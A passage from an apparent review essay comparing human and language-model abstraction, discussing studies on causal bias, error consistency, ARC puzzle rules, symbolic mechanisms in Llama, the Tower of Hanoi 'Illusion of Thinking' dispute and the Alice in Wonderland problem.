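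*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) provides a more systematic comparison, of causal reasoning in more than 20 models and 48 undergraduates. It uses 11 kinds of question about two independent causes that can produce the same effect, such as rain and a sprinkler, which can both make a lawn wet.

People tend to depart from the standard theory of causal inference in two ways on such questions. If the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on should make rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water, but people lower their estimate too little. And if they know nothing about the lawn, news about the sprinkler shouldn't affect their estimate of rain, but it does. Most of the models did neither, adjusting strongly when one cause explained the effect and otherwise treating the causes as independent.

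Because the instructions describe the causes as independent, it is an error to let news about one affect belief in the other before the effect is known. Once the effect is known, an adjustment that seems too small may not be an error. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each have a 50% chance. If each always wets the lawn and nothing else does, the probability of rain given a wet lawn is 100% with the sprinkler off and 50% with it on. If each works only 60% of the time and something unmentioned wets the lawn 20% of the time, the probabilities are 77% and 56%. A person who suspects other causes should therefore adjust less. Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to the answers and found that people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes, while most language models relied more heavily on the stated ones.

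The questions give no base rates, so there are no correct probabilities to score against. But Dettki and colleagues checked whether a solver's answers were consistent with one another. They fitted the causal model to the answers to ten of the questions and used it to predict the answer to the eleventh. For several language models, the predictions were about as good as for people, or better. Asking the language models to reason step by step improved the predictions, especially when the researchers had added irrelevant text.

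In some versions, random strings of characters replaced meaningful names such as "interest rates", so the models could not rely on what they knew about economics. If a solver's answers still fit one causal structure, that is good evidence of abstraction, whatever the solver's biases. The 48 people saw only the original stories, so the study can't show whether the random strings would have disrupted their answers more or less than the models' answers.

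### More accurate on silhouettes, but with different mistakes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) used error consistency to compare 45 vision models with people. One test was to sort 80 silhouettes into 16 object categories. Silhouettes have no texture or inner detail, so classifying them depends on overall shape. Ten people had classified the images in an earlier study.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people. Only four of those shared people's errors as closely as people shared one another's. For the other 30, the median error consistency (kappa) was 78% of the human level. Individual models differed widely. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared little of their error pattern. CLIP, an older model of a similar type, was about as accurate as people and came close to the human level of error consistency.

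Across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Contrary to the paper's title, the models did not become steadily less human as they became more accurate. But the correlation is weak, so accuracy is a poor predictor of whether a model errs where people do.

Some of the shortfall in consistency may come from the measure itself, because a difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. Athreya and Malladi argue that the measure isn't responsible because kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that correction doesn't remove the limit. If a person scores 80% and a model scores 95%, they would agree on 77% of items by chance. Even if the person missed every item that the model missed, they would agree on only 85% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.35. A model that named every silhouette correctly would have a kappa of 0 with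 every person, so a low kappa doesn't show that a model is bad at recognising shapes.

So a high kappa can't be a requirement for abstraction, because a model could then fail the requirement by improving. A defender of the humanlikeness standard could instead ask that any remaining errors be humanlike. But with 80 images, a model that scores 95% makes only four errors, too few to reveal a pattern.

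Athreya and Malladi are interested in a different use of the measure. Designers have begun to use vision models in place of human viewers, for example to check whether a chart is easy to read. A model used this way needs to make humanlike errors. If it detects groupings that people miss, it is a bad substitute for them, however accurate it is.

### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

Researchers can also compare the wrong answers themselves. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started with a program that solved an ARC puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or model had given. The researchers reconstructed these programs from the answers rather than from rules that anyone stated.

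In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer matched the output of a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature like this was the most common type of error for both people and models. Both also tended to settle on rules that were simpler than the right one or explained only some of the examples.

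On a single attempt, two of the model set-ups, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning effort, scored 81% and 72%, compared with 60% for people. Their errors on these puzzles were also the hardest to tell from human ones. Given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, classifiers identified the model's error only 57% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For GPT-OSS-120B at lower effort, when it was less accurate than people, the rate was 68% to 77%.

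But the models and people made these errors on different puzzles. Across puzzles, people's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A model can therefore pass one test of humanlike errors and fail another on the same data.

The evidence that people and models make similar mistakes is also weaker than the evidence that they find different puzzles hard. The method reconstructed only about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the models'. It looked only for rules close to the correct one, so it was more likely to miss stranger errors, where people and models might differ most. The classifiers' results come from the 56 puzzles on which people and every model set-up had made mistakes, while the correlations between success rates cover all 400.

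## Whether a model must reach its answers in a humanlike way

A model may make humanlike mistakes through a process very different from a person's. Some defenders of the humanlikeness standard therefore care more about mechanism than about errors, and want a model to reach its answers roughly as a person would. It is easy to confuse this with wanting the mechanism to be general, meaning that it works on cases that are new to the model, but a mechanism can be humanlike without being general, or general without being humanlike.

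### General methods and human methods

Addition provides examples of all four combinations.

| Way of adding | General | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Working in columns and carrying | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing small sums by heart | No | Yes |
| Looking sums up in a huge stored table | No | No |
| The trigonometric method described below | Yes, within its range | No |

Millière and Rathkopf wouldn't call a stored table of answers competent at addition, but they would call a network competent if it had learned a general algorithm, even one that differs from the algorithm people use.

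Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that outputs alone cannot show how a model reaches its answers, citing the philosopher Ned Block's point that a large enough lookup table could match any behaviour. The argument is correct in principle, but a table of all sums of two 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries. No model can store that many, so a model that reliably adds random 20-digit numbers must have a more compact method. Behaviour on new cases can therefore be good evidence that a model's method is general, but it is much weaker evidence of which general method the model uses.

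The trigonometric method comes from the small networks that learn to add as if on a clock. Neel Nanda and others found it inside a network trained on a clock with 113 hours. It is easier to follow on an ordinary 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2:

1. The network places each number on a circle, with 30 degrees to the hour. This puts 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
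2. It combines the two positions by multiplying, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(x + y − 30°*c*). The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The right answer scores only 0.13 higher than its neighbours, and on a 113-hour clock the gap would be less than 0.002. The network widens the gap by using several circles at once, with different step sizes. If each hour is 150 degrees on a second circle, the neighbours score −0.87 on it. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else.

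Nobody adds like this, but the method gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers on the 113-hour clock, and Nanda's network saw only about 30% of them in training. However, the network has no position for the number 120 and couldn't use a 114-hour clock without more training. A method is general only relative to some range of cases, and column addition covers a far wider range than this method does.

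### The charge of mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's strategy must lack generality if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the model scores as well as people or better. The clock network is a counterexample, since its strategy is reliable but very unlike the human one.

They consider the objection that human thinking seems to be the obvious yardstick, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They reply that human thinking is a good guide to which abilities to look for in a model, but that a model shouldn't have to match it to have those abilities. If an ability were defined partly by its physical basis in a brain, for example, no computer could have it and experiments would be pointless. They would therefore compare algorithms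 and leave out the hardware.

Someone can prefer human methods without being a chauvinist, because human concepts have a long record of working in new situations. Finding one in a model is therefore some reason to expect the model to generalize, though that evidence becomes redundant once generalization can be tested directly. Addition modulo 113 allows a direct test because it has only 12,769 sums to check. Nobody can check every grid to which an ARC puzzle's rule might apply, so in that case it matters whether rules that people wouldn't use fail more often.

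### The rules behind correct answers

Beger and colleagues collected rules of both kinds in their study of ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as above and below. The designers meant its 480 tasks to be easy for people. Three reasoning models from 2025 had to state a rule in words and produce the output grid. The human grids and rules came from an earlier study.

With one attempt per task, o3 got 77.1% right and people got 73.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2%, although Claude would have got 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format had counted.

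Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. An intended rule captures the concept the puzzle is about. An unintended rule fits the examples but misses the concept, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. The results below cover only correct answers, from runs in which the models read the grids as numbers and could use Python. o3 scored 75.6% in that setting.

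| Rule behind a correct answer | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Wrong | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Unclassified | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Without Python, o3 scored 77.1%, and about 32% of its correct answers came with such a rule.

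One of o3's unintended rules was for a puzzle about above and below. The intended solution was to notice which colour was out of place, but o3's rule depended on which colour had the highest code number. These numbers are arbitrary, and in both examples the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher one.

Claude found a cleverer substitute in a puzzle where the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Its rule picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That often works, because a shape loses visible cells when others cover it. It would fail if the top shape were a thin cross and the bottom one a nearly uncovered square.

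The difference between 27% for o3 and 7% for people is less certain than it looks. O3 and people gave almost the same share of intended rules, so the contrast depends on the 18.8% of human rules that nobody could classify, most of which were missing or unclear. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%. That is very unlikely, and excluding them gives 9%, but better records of the human rules would have removed the uncertainty.

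The earlier study also kept no rules for people's wrong answers. For o3, 52% of the rules behind wrong answers were unintended, a much larger share than for its right answers. People who answered wrongly may also have used many unintended rules, so the 7% can't be used as an estimate for all human attempts.

The formats differed too. People saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't sort colours by code number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to read the puzzles as numbers, but nobody has tested this. When o3 worked from pictures, 30% of its correct answers still came with unintended or wrong rules. This isn't a direct comparison with people either, because o3 could use image-processing code and had to answer in colour codes.

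### Better rules than answers

Pictures reduced the models' accuracy enormously. Even with Python, o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly. Its rules held up better.

| Working from pictures, with Python | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

In the text condition, where o3 read the grids as numbers, it got 76% of the grids right but gave the intended rule for about 57% of all tasks, so accuracy overstated its grasp of the concepts. When it saw pictures, accuracy understated its grasp, because many failures came from misreading the size of a grid or placing an object slightly wrong. Seeing and drawing accurately were auxiliary demands for someone who wants to know whether the model found the concept.

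All of this treats a stated rule as a guide to how the model solved the puzzle. The output grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of cases, and in 98% for o3 working from text, which supports this. But a model could reach a grid in some other way and then write a rule to match. The rules also weren't very stable. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 tasks three times, o3's rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54% of them, so a stated rule seems to describe one attempt more than a settled way of solving that puzzle.

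### Whether unintended rules fail on new cases

The usual reply to the charge of chauvinism is that unintended rules are bad because they will fail elsewhere. The ConceptARC data allow a first check, since the test grid in each puzzle is itself a new case. The published percentages imply these counts for the text condition:

| Model | Correct grids with an intended rule | Correct grids with an unintended rule |
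|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Nearly half of o3's unintended rules failed on the first new grid. Careless execution can't explain much of this, because the grids o3 produced almost always followed from its rules.

However, "failure" here means giving an answer other than the one the designers intended. An intended rule gives that answer by definition, as long as the solver applies it properly. An unintended rule also fits every example, so nothing in the puzzle proves it wrong. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect.

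The sum of 9 and 5 on a clock doesn't depend on how people add, so a model can get it right every time using a method people don't use. The answer to an ARC puzzle, by contrast, depends partly on which rule people find natural. ARC's creator, François Chollet, deliberately based the puzzles on human ideas about objects, number and space. A model that infers different rules will keep getting answers marked wrong even if it applies those rules perfectly. This is a good reason to want humanlike concepts in a system that has to guess what people mean, but a much weaker reason to say that the system can't abstract.

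A stronger criticism of rules about colour codes, which doesn't depend on human taste, is that recoding the colours leaves the puzzle the same but can change the rule's answer. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digit codes with symbols such as "!" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) and its harder successor.

| Puzzles | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
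|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The model lost about 14 points on the first set, so its success depended partly on the digits. It may have been using numerical rules, but it may instead have had more practice at reading grids of digits, or the symbols may have been harder to keep apart. To test whether numerical rules explain the drop, researchers could take the puzzles for which a model stated such a rule and recode only the colours that matter to that rule. If the model was following the rule, its answers should change as the rule predicts.

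### Five uses of one rule

A more direct way to test whether a rule is general is to have the model use it for several things. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, did this with 400 ARC puzzles, borrowing the idea from the potemkin benchmark. After seeing the examples for a puzzle, a model had to do five separate tasks:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
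- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The five models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58%. On P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles written for the study, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Part of this gap arises because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. If GPT-5.4's results on the five tasks were unrelated, its pass rates on the individual tasks would predict that it passes all five on 34% of the puzzles. It passed all five on 47%. Members of the research team checked that each P-ARC puzzle was solvable in the ordinary way, with several attempts allowed, but nobody measured how often people pass all five tasks, so a figure of 8% could be far below the human rate or close to it.

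The program results are more informative about generality. Beger and colleagues ran each program on many newly generated grids, so a rule that worked once by luck would usually fail. On P-ARC, Claude solved 64% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but wrote a fully correct program for only 25%. Across the models, 85% of the failed programs on these puzzles ran but produced a wrong grid, so errors that stopped a program weren't the main problem. But some rules are easy to see and hard to program, which may account for part of the gap.

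How general a program looks also depends on which new grids it is tested on. In one puzzle, every example is a three-by-three grid in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. One generator keeps new grids at that size, while another allows wider grids and divides each row into thirds. When the researchers tested programs on grids from the broader generator, accuracy across the puzzles fell to about 3%. This drop is hardly a failure of abstraction, because the examples contained no hint of how to extend the rule.

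Beger and colleagues rely most on cases where a model contradicted its own program. When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer on one of the 400 puzzles, the program agreed with the answer only 21% of the time. That figure was bound to be low, because a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer. A more useful measure is how often models that had written a correct program got the other tasks wrong, which the published counts also show.

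| Task, after a correct program | Errors on the 400 ARC puzzles | Errors on P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Judging one pair | 7% | 19% |
| Inventing a pair | 16% | 40% |
| Working backwards | 10% | 30% |

These are substantial error rates for a model that could write down the rule. But each task was a fresh conversation in which the model couldn't see the program it had written, so some of the errors may come from ordinary inconsistency between attempts. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs.

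The researchers tested this on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. Trying five different tasks once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying one task five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Excluding the task of inventing a pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. For these puzzles at least, most failures seem to come from unreliability that any repeated test would expose. The results show little sign of a rule that works for one purpose but not others.

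### Symbols inside a language model

To find out what method a model uses, researchers can also look inside it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama3-70B, a model from Meta with public weights, on a very simple kind of rule. The model saw two examples and had to complete a third:

- cat lamp cat
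- river stone river
- cloud fork …

After "cloud fork", the next word is "cloud" if the problem follows an ABA pattern and "fork" if it follows ABB. The words were random, so no memorised phrase could help, and Llama got 95% right.

The mechanism consists of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. It works in three stages:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They mark "cat" and "river" as repeats of the first word, which amounts to labelling them A.
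2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" read those labels and predict that the next label will also be A.
3. In the later layers, "retrieval heads" look up which word is A in the unfinished example and produce "cloud".

Because a model can encode information it never uses, Yang and colleagues also tested whether these labels affect its answers. They made pairs of problems in which each example ended with the same word, but that word was an A in one problem and a B in the other. When they copied the relevant heads' activity from one problem to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that fitted the copied label. The final words were identical, so the shift came from the word's role.

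They also disabled the heads with the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the weakest heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to do as much damage.

This is good evidence of a method that works for arbitrary words. The method isn't perfectly abstract, because the labels still carried some trace of the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this trace might explain content effects in models.

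Whether people use the same method is an open question. Psychologists have used the same patterns to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants and to argue that people process symbols. But an infant could learn ABA without these three stages. Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain may do something similar, but leave the question to future work.

### What makes such a mechanism appear

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, with one example before each question. To test whether a network represented roles, they averaged its activity at the end of ABA examples and did the same for ABB examples. They then took its activity on a new ABA problem, subtracted the ABA average, and added the ABB average. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the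 answer that ABB would require.

More varied training data raised the flip rate. The rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. With two rules, it was 5% for a vocabulary of 100 words and about 100% for 500 words. With ten rules and 100 words, it was 95%.

Their most useful experiment for judging generality gave some networks a shortcut. In the extreme version, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. If "cat" is always an A, a network can recognise ABA by detecting "cat" in third place, without comparing words. Networks trained this way did almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98% for networks trained without the shortcut.

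Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A became B. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on the shortcut failed and those trained without it did well. The two groups had scored the same before this test, in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The worry about alternative rules was justified here, and comparing the networks with people would have added nothing.

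The link between mechanism and generality wasn't perfect, however. Networks with large vocabularies passed the reversed test even after training on the shortcut. The 98% flip rate without the shortcut is typical of large vocabularies, so some of these networks may have passed with little sign of the role representation that the flip rate measures. They may have used another general method that the intervention didn't detect.

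The small networks also differed from Llama in developing only the first of its three stages. Instead of the other two, they stored the two words of the question separately and rotated their internal representation so that the right word ended up where the network reads its answer. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%. If machines can solve such a simple task in more than one general way, it would be odd to accept only the human way.

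### From one task to another

Finding the mechanism in Llama refutes the claim that language models can only repeat sequences they have memorised, but it doesn't show that Llama uses the mechanism for every abstract problem. Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that carry "function vectors", compact task representations that other researchers had identified. They measured this overlap on ABA and ABB problems, so it doesn't show what the heads do on other problems.

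Other tasks also need more than roles. ABA requires noticing that two words are the same, a letter-string problem requires finding the next letter, and an ARC puzzle may require recognising a partly hidden object. Gemma, the small model, copied unchanged letters but usually got predecessors wrong, so it may have handled the roles correctly and failed only because it couldn't find the preceding letter.

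To show that Llama uses these heads on rearranged alphabets, researchers would have to repeat the copying and disabling experiments on those alphabets. If disabling the heads ruined Llama's answers in the ordinary alphabet but had no effect on them in a rearranged one, Llama would have the mechanism but not use it in the unfamiliar case. If disabling them ruined the answers in both, and Llama with the heads intact still did worse in the rearranged alphabet, the drop would probably come from some other step, such as finding the next letter.

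## Whether a model should be more robust than people

A solver with a general method should cope when only the surface of a problem changes. People often don't cope, but supporters of the absolute robustness standard refuse to accept that as an excuse for a machine. Their argument runs:

1. Whoever has an abstraction can apply it, whatever the problem looks like on the surface.
2. People who have the abstraction still slip, because their memory and attention are limited.
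3. Machines don't have those limits.
4. So a machine that does worse on altered problems lacks the abstraction, even if people do worse too.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to this argument in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, where he writes that people often fail for lack of memory, but that language models, "with gigabytes of memory, shouldn't have the same excuse". He was defending a study by Apple researchers that set off the best-known dispute about the standard.

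### The Tower of Hanoi

The study's most discussed puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Before the largest disk can move, all the smaller ones must be on the spare peg. If getting them there takes *T* moves, moving the largest disk takes one more and putting the others back on top takes another *T*, so each extra disk turns *T* moves into 2*T* + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7, five take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

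The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi doesn't change as the stack grows. Someone who understands it for three disks also understands it for ten, but has far more opportunities to make a mistake with ten.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves. Near the point of collapse, the models started to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

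Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

### The missing human baseline

A reporter for VentureBeat asked the researchers how they knew that people's accuracy wouldn't fall in the same way, since the study had tested no people. Marcus calls this a real weakness in the paper's argument and grants that many people get the eight-disk puzzle wrong. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that the researchers weren't claiming people have no limits. Mirzadeh put more weight on the models' failure to benefit from the supplied method and on the illogical steps in their written reasoning.

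But people might not follow a supplied method perfectly for 255 moves either. No published study appears to have given people the same task. For a matched baseline, they would have to type out the whole list of moves without disks or feedback, though they could take notes and reread them, as a model can. Marcus says a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, but a child playing with real disks can see the current position at every step.

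In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus gives another answer that doesn't depend on how well people do. Cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make arithmetical errors, so "we have every right to expect machines to do things we can't". Ordinary programs already solve the Tower of Hanoi without mistakes. This is a good reason to want a better machine, but it doesn't show what the failing machine lacks. A calculator with a weak battery can also fail to do what we reasonably expect, even though its method for addition is correct.

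### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the models ran into limits on answer length. Models write text in chunks called tokens, and each move takes about ten. Listing the moves for fifteen disks would therefore take about 328,000 tokens, but the models Apple tested could write at most 64,000.

The token limit explains failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 disks or more, but eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But a model that stops early should leave a short list of correct moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the list.

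Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. They ran only ten trials per size, and finding the best next move from the middle of a solution is harder than continuing a pattern, even though the position contains all the information needed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that long answers were the whole problem.

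Lawsen's other main objection was plainly right, because Apple's study had scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that can't be solved. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

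Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on the solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with a boat for two, where Apple's models had failed with three pairs, and it managed as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but they are easy because one pair can row back and forth, taking one other pair each time. Gemini had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So it could list about 200 moves when each followed a simple routine. In the Tower of Hanoi, it also had to keep track of where every disk was.

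Lawsen's comment is right that some of the puzzles were impossible, even though Lawsen wrote it with a great deal of help from Claude Opus and later acknowledged that it had begun as a joke. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses the comment as an error-ridden joke.

### Whether models have limits of their own

A language model can have gigabytes of memory and still lose track of a disk. At each move, it has to find the relevant facts in everything it has written so far, and it may find the wrong ones. Even a tiny error rate matters in a long solution. If a solver knows the method perfectly but slips at random on a small share of moves, its chance of finishing without a mistake is:

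| Disks | Moves | One slip in 100 moves | One slip in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |

A falling score on longer puzzles is therefore compatible with knowing the whole method. But a constant rate of slips per move doesn't fit Apple's results very well. According to Marcus, Claude solved slightly under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. A constant rate that gives 80% at seven disks would give about 64% at eight. Claude must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle, or handled it differently.

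Random word choice wasn't the cause either. Language models normally pick each token partly by chance, and Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1. The model then failed completely at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with it on.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, found a limit that could make models err more often as their answers get longer. They gave models several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Downloadable models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters did worse on that problem when they had to solve others first. The leading commercial models were less affected. The researchers think this decline occurs because the models' attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier text, is spread over reasoning that no longer matters. People also get distracted, but for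 different reasons.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates knowing a method from carrying it out. Its version of the Tower of Hanoi always has ten disks, but the number of opening moves the model must give varies. The disks are labelled in random order so that a model can't recite a memorised solution. The prompt also explains that the position of the rightmost 1 in the move number, written in binary, shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, with its rightmost 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased.

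Shojaee and colleagues treat failure to execute a known method as a failure of reasoning. That is a defensible use of "reasoning", but failing to execute a method isn't the same as lacking the abstraction. A person who can explain long division but makes mistakes on a 200-digit example has a problem with execution.

When a model can run code, it no longer has to carry out every step itself. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models, Sol and Opus, on circuit problems of increasing depth. Without tools, Sol solved 10 out of 10 problems at depth 15 and Opus solved 6, but each solved only 3 out of 100 at depth 127. At the greatest depth, letting them run code raised accuracy from about 1% to 88%. Lawsen had similar success when he asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, though he ran only a few trials. His result is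 also weaker evidence of understanding, because the program is a textbook exercise that models could have memorised.

Apple's researchers object that tools defeat the purpose of the test, much as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. They are right if the test is meant to show whether the model can execute the method unaided, since a program can't show that. But if the test is meant to show whether the model knows the general method, a correct program for an unfamiliar problem is better evidence than a list of 255 moves.

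The claim that machines lack human limits therefore holds for conventional programs but not for the language models in this dispute. Those models' limits also change from one generation to the next. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of complexity. GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, typically broke down between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or steps. Models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that made the collapse famous.

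### Changing a problem without making it harder

When a model fails a long puzzle, the puzzle's length may be the reason. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a two-sentence puzzle: "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In general, if Alice has *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1.

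The researchers changed only the numbers in the problem, leaving its structure intact, and ran each version many times. A solver that uses the structure should do about equally well on every version. The test compares the model's own scores across versions, so it needs no human scores.

In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Averaged over versions and prompts, GPT-4o scored 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while many other models scored close to zero.

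Nezhurina and colleagues also checked for auxiliary demands. They kept the family and changed the question, asking how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Most models did well on all three, including some that never solved the original, although the last question has the same answer as the original. So the models could add one and count Alice as a girl, but often left her out when asked how many sisters her brother has. The most common wrong answer was the number of sisters the problem gives Alice.

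This is much stronger evidence than the Hanoi collapse that the models lack a general method. The problem requires almost no memory, the models could do the component steps, and their success depended on numbers that shouldn't matter.

It does, however, rely on a judgment that the versions are equally hard. The formula is the same in each, but difficulty also depends on the solver. Shojaee and colleagues note that how hard one of their own puzzles is for a model may depend more on what the model saw in training than on the number of steps. If people also did worse when Alice had more sisters than brothers, the versions wouldn't be equally hard for them either. That would be surprising, but it wouldn't show that GPT-4 was reliably using *M* + 1.

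A model can also learn one template without learning the general method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the first version of the study, solved three of the four original versions of the problem every time. It did much worse on a closely related problem in which Alice and Bob are siblings and the question is about Alice's brothers. Nezhurina and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern by training a small Llama model on the original problem. Once a problem is public, researchers therefore have to change its template as well as its numbers.

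OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was close to perfect on the original problem, the version with Bob, and a harder problem about cousins. Its scores varied widely only on a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, where it scored below 60% with one number and above 80% with another. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that later reasoning models did far better on these problems than ordinary language models had. The scores of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones still varied widely between versions of the same problem.

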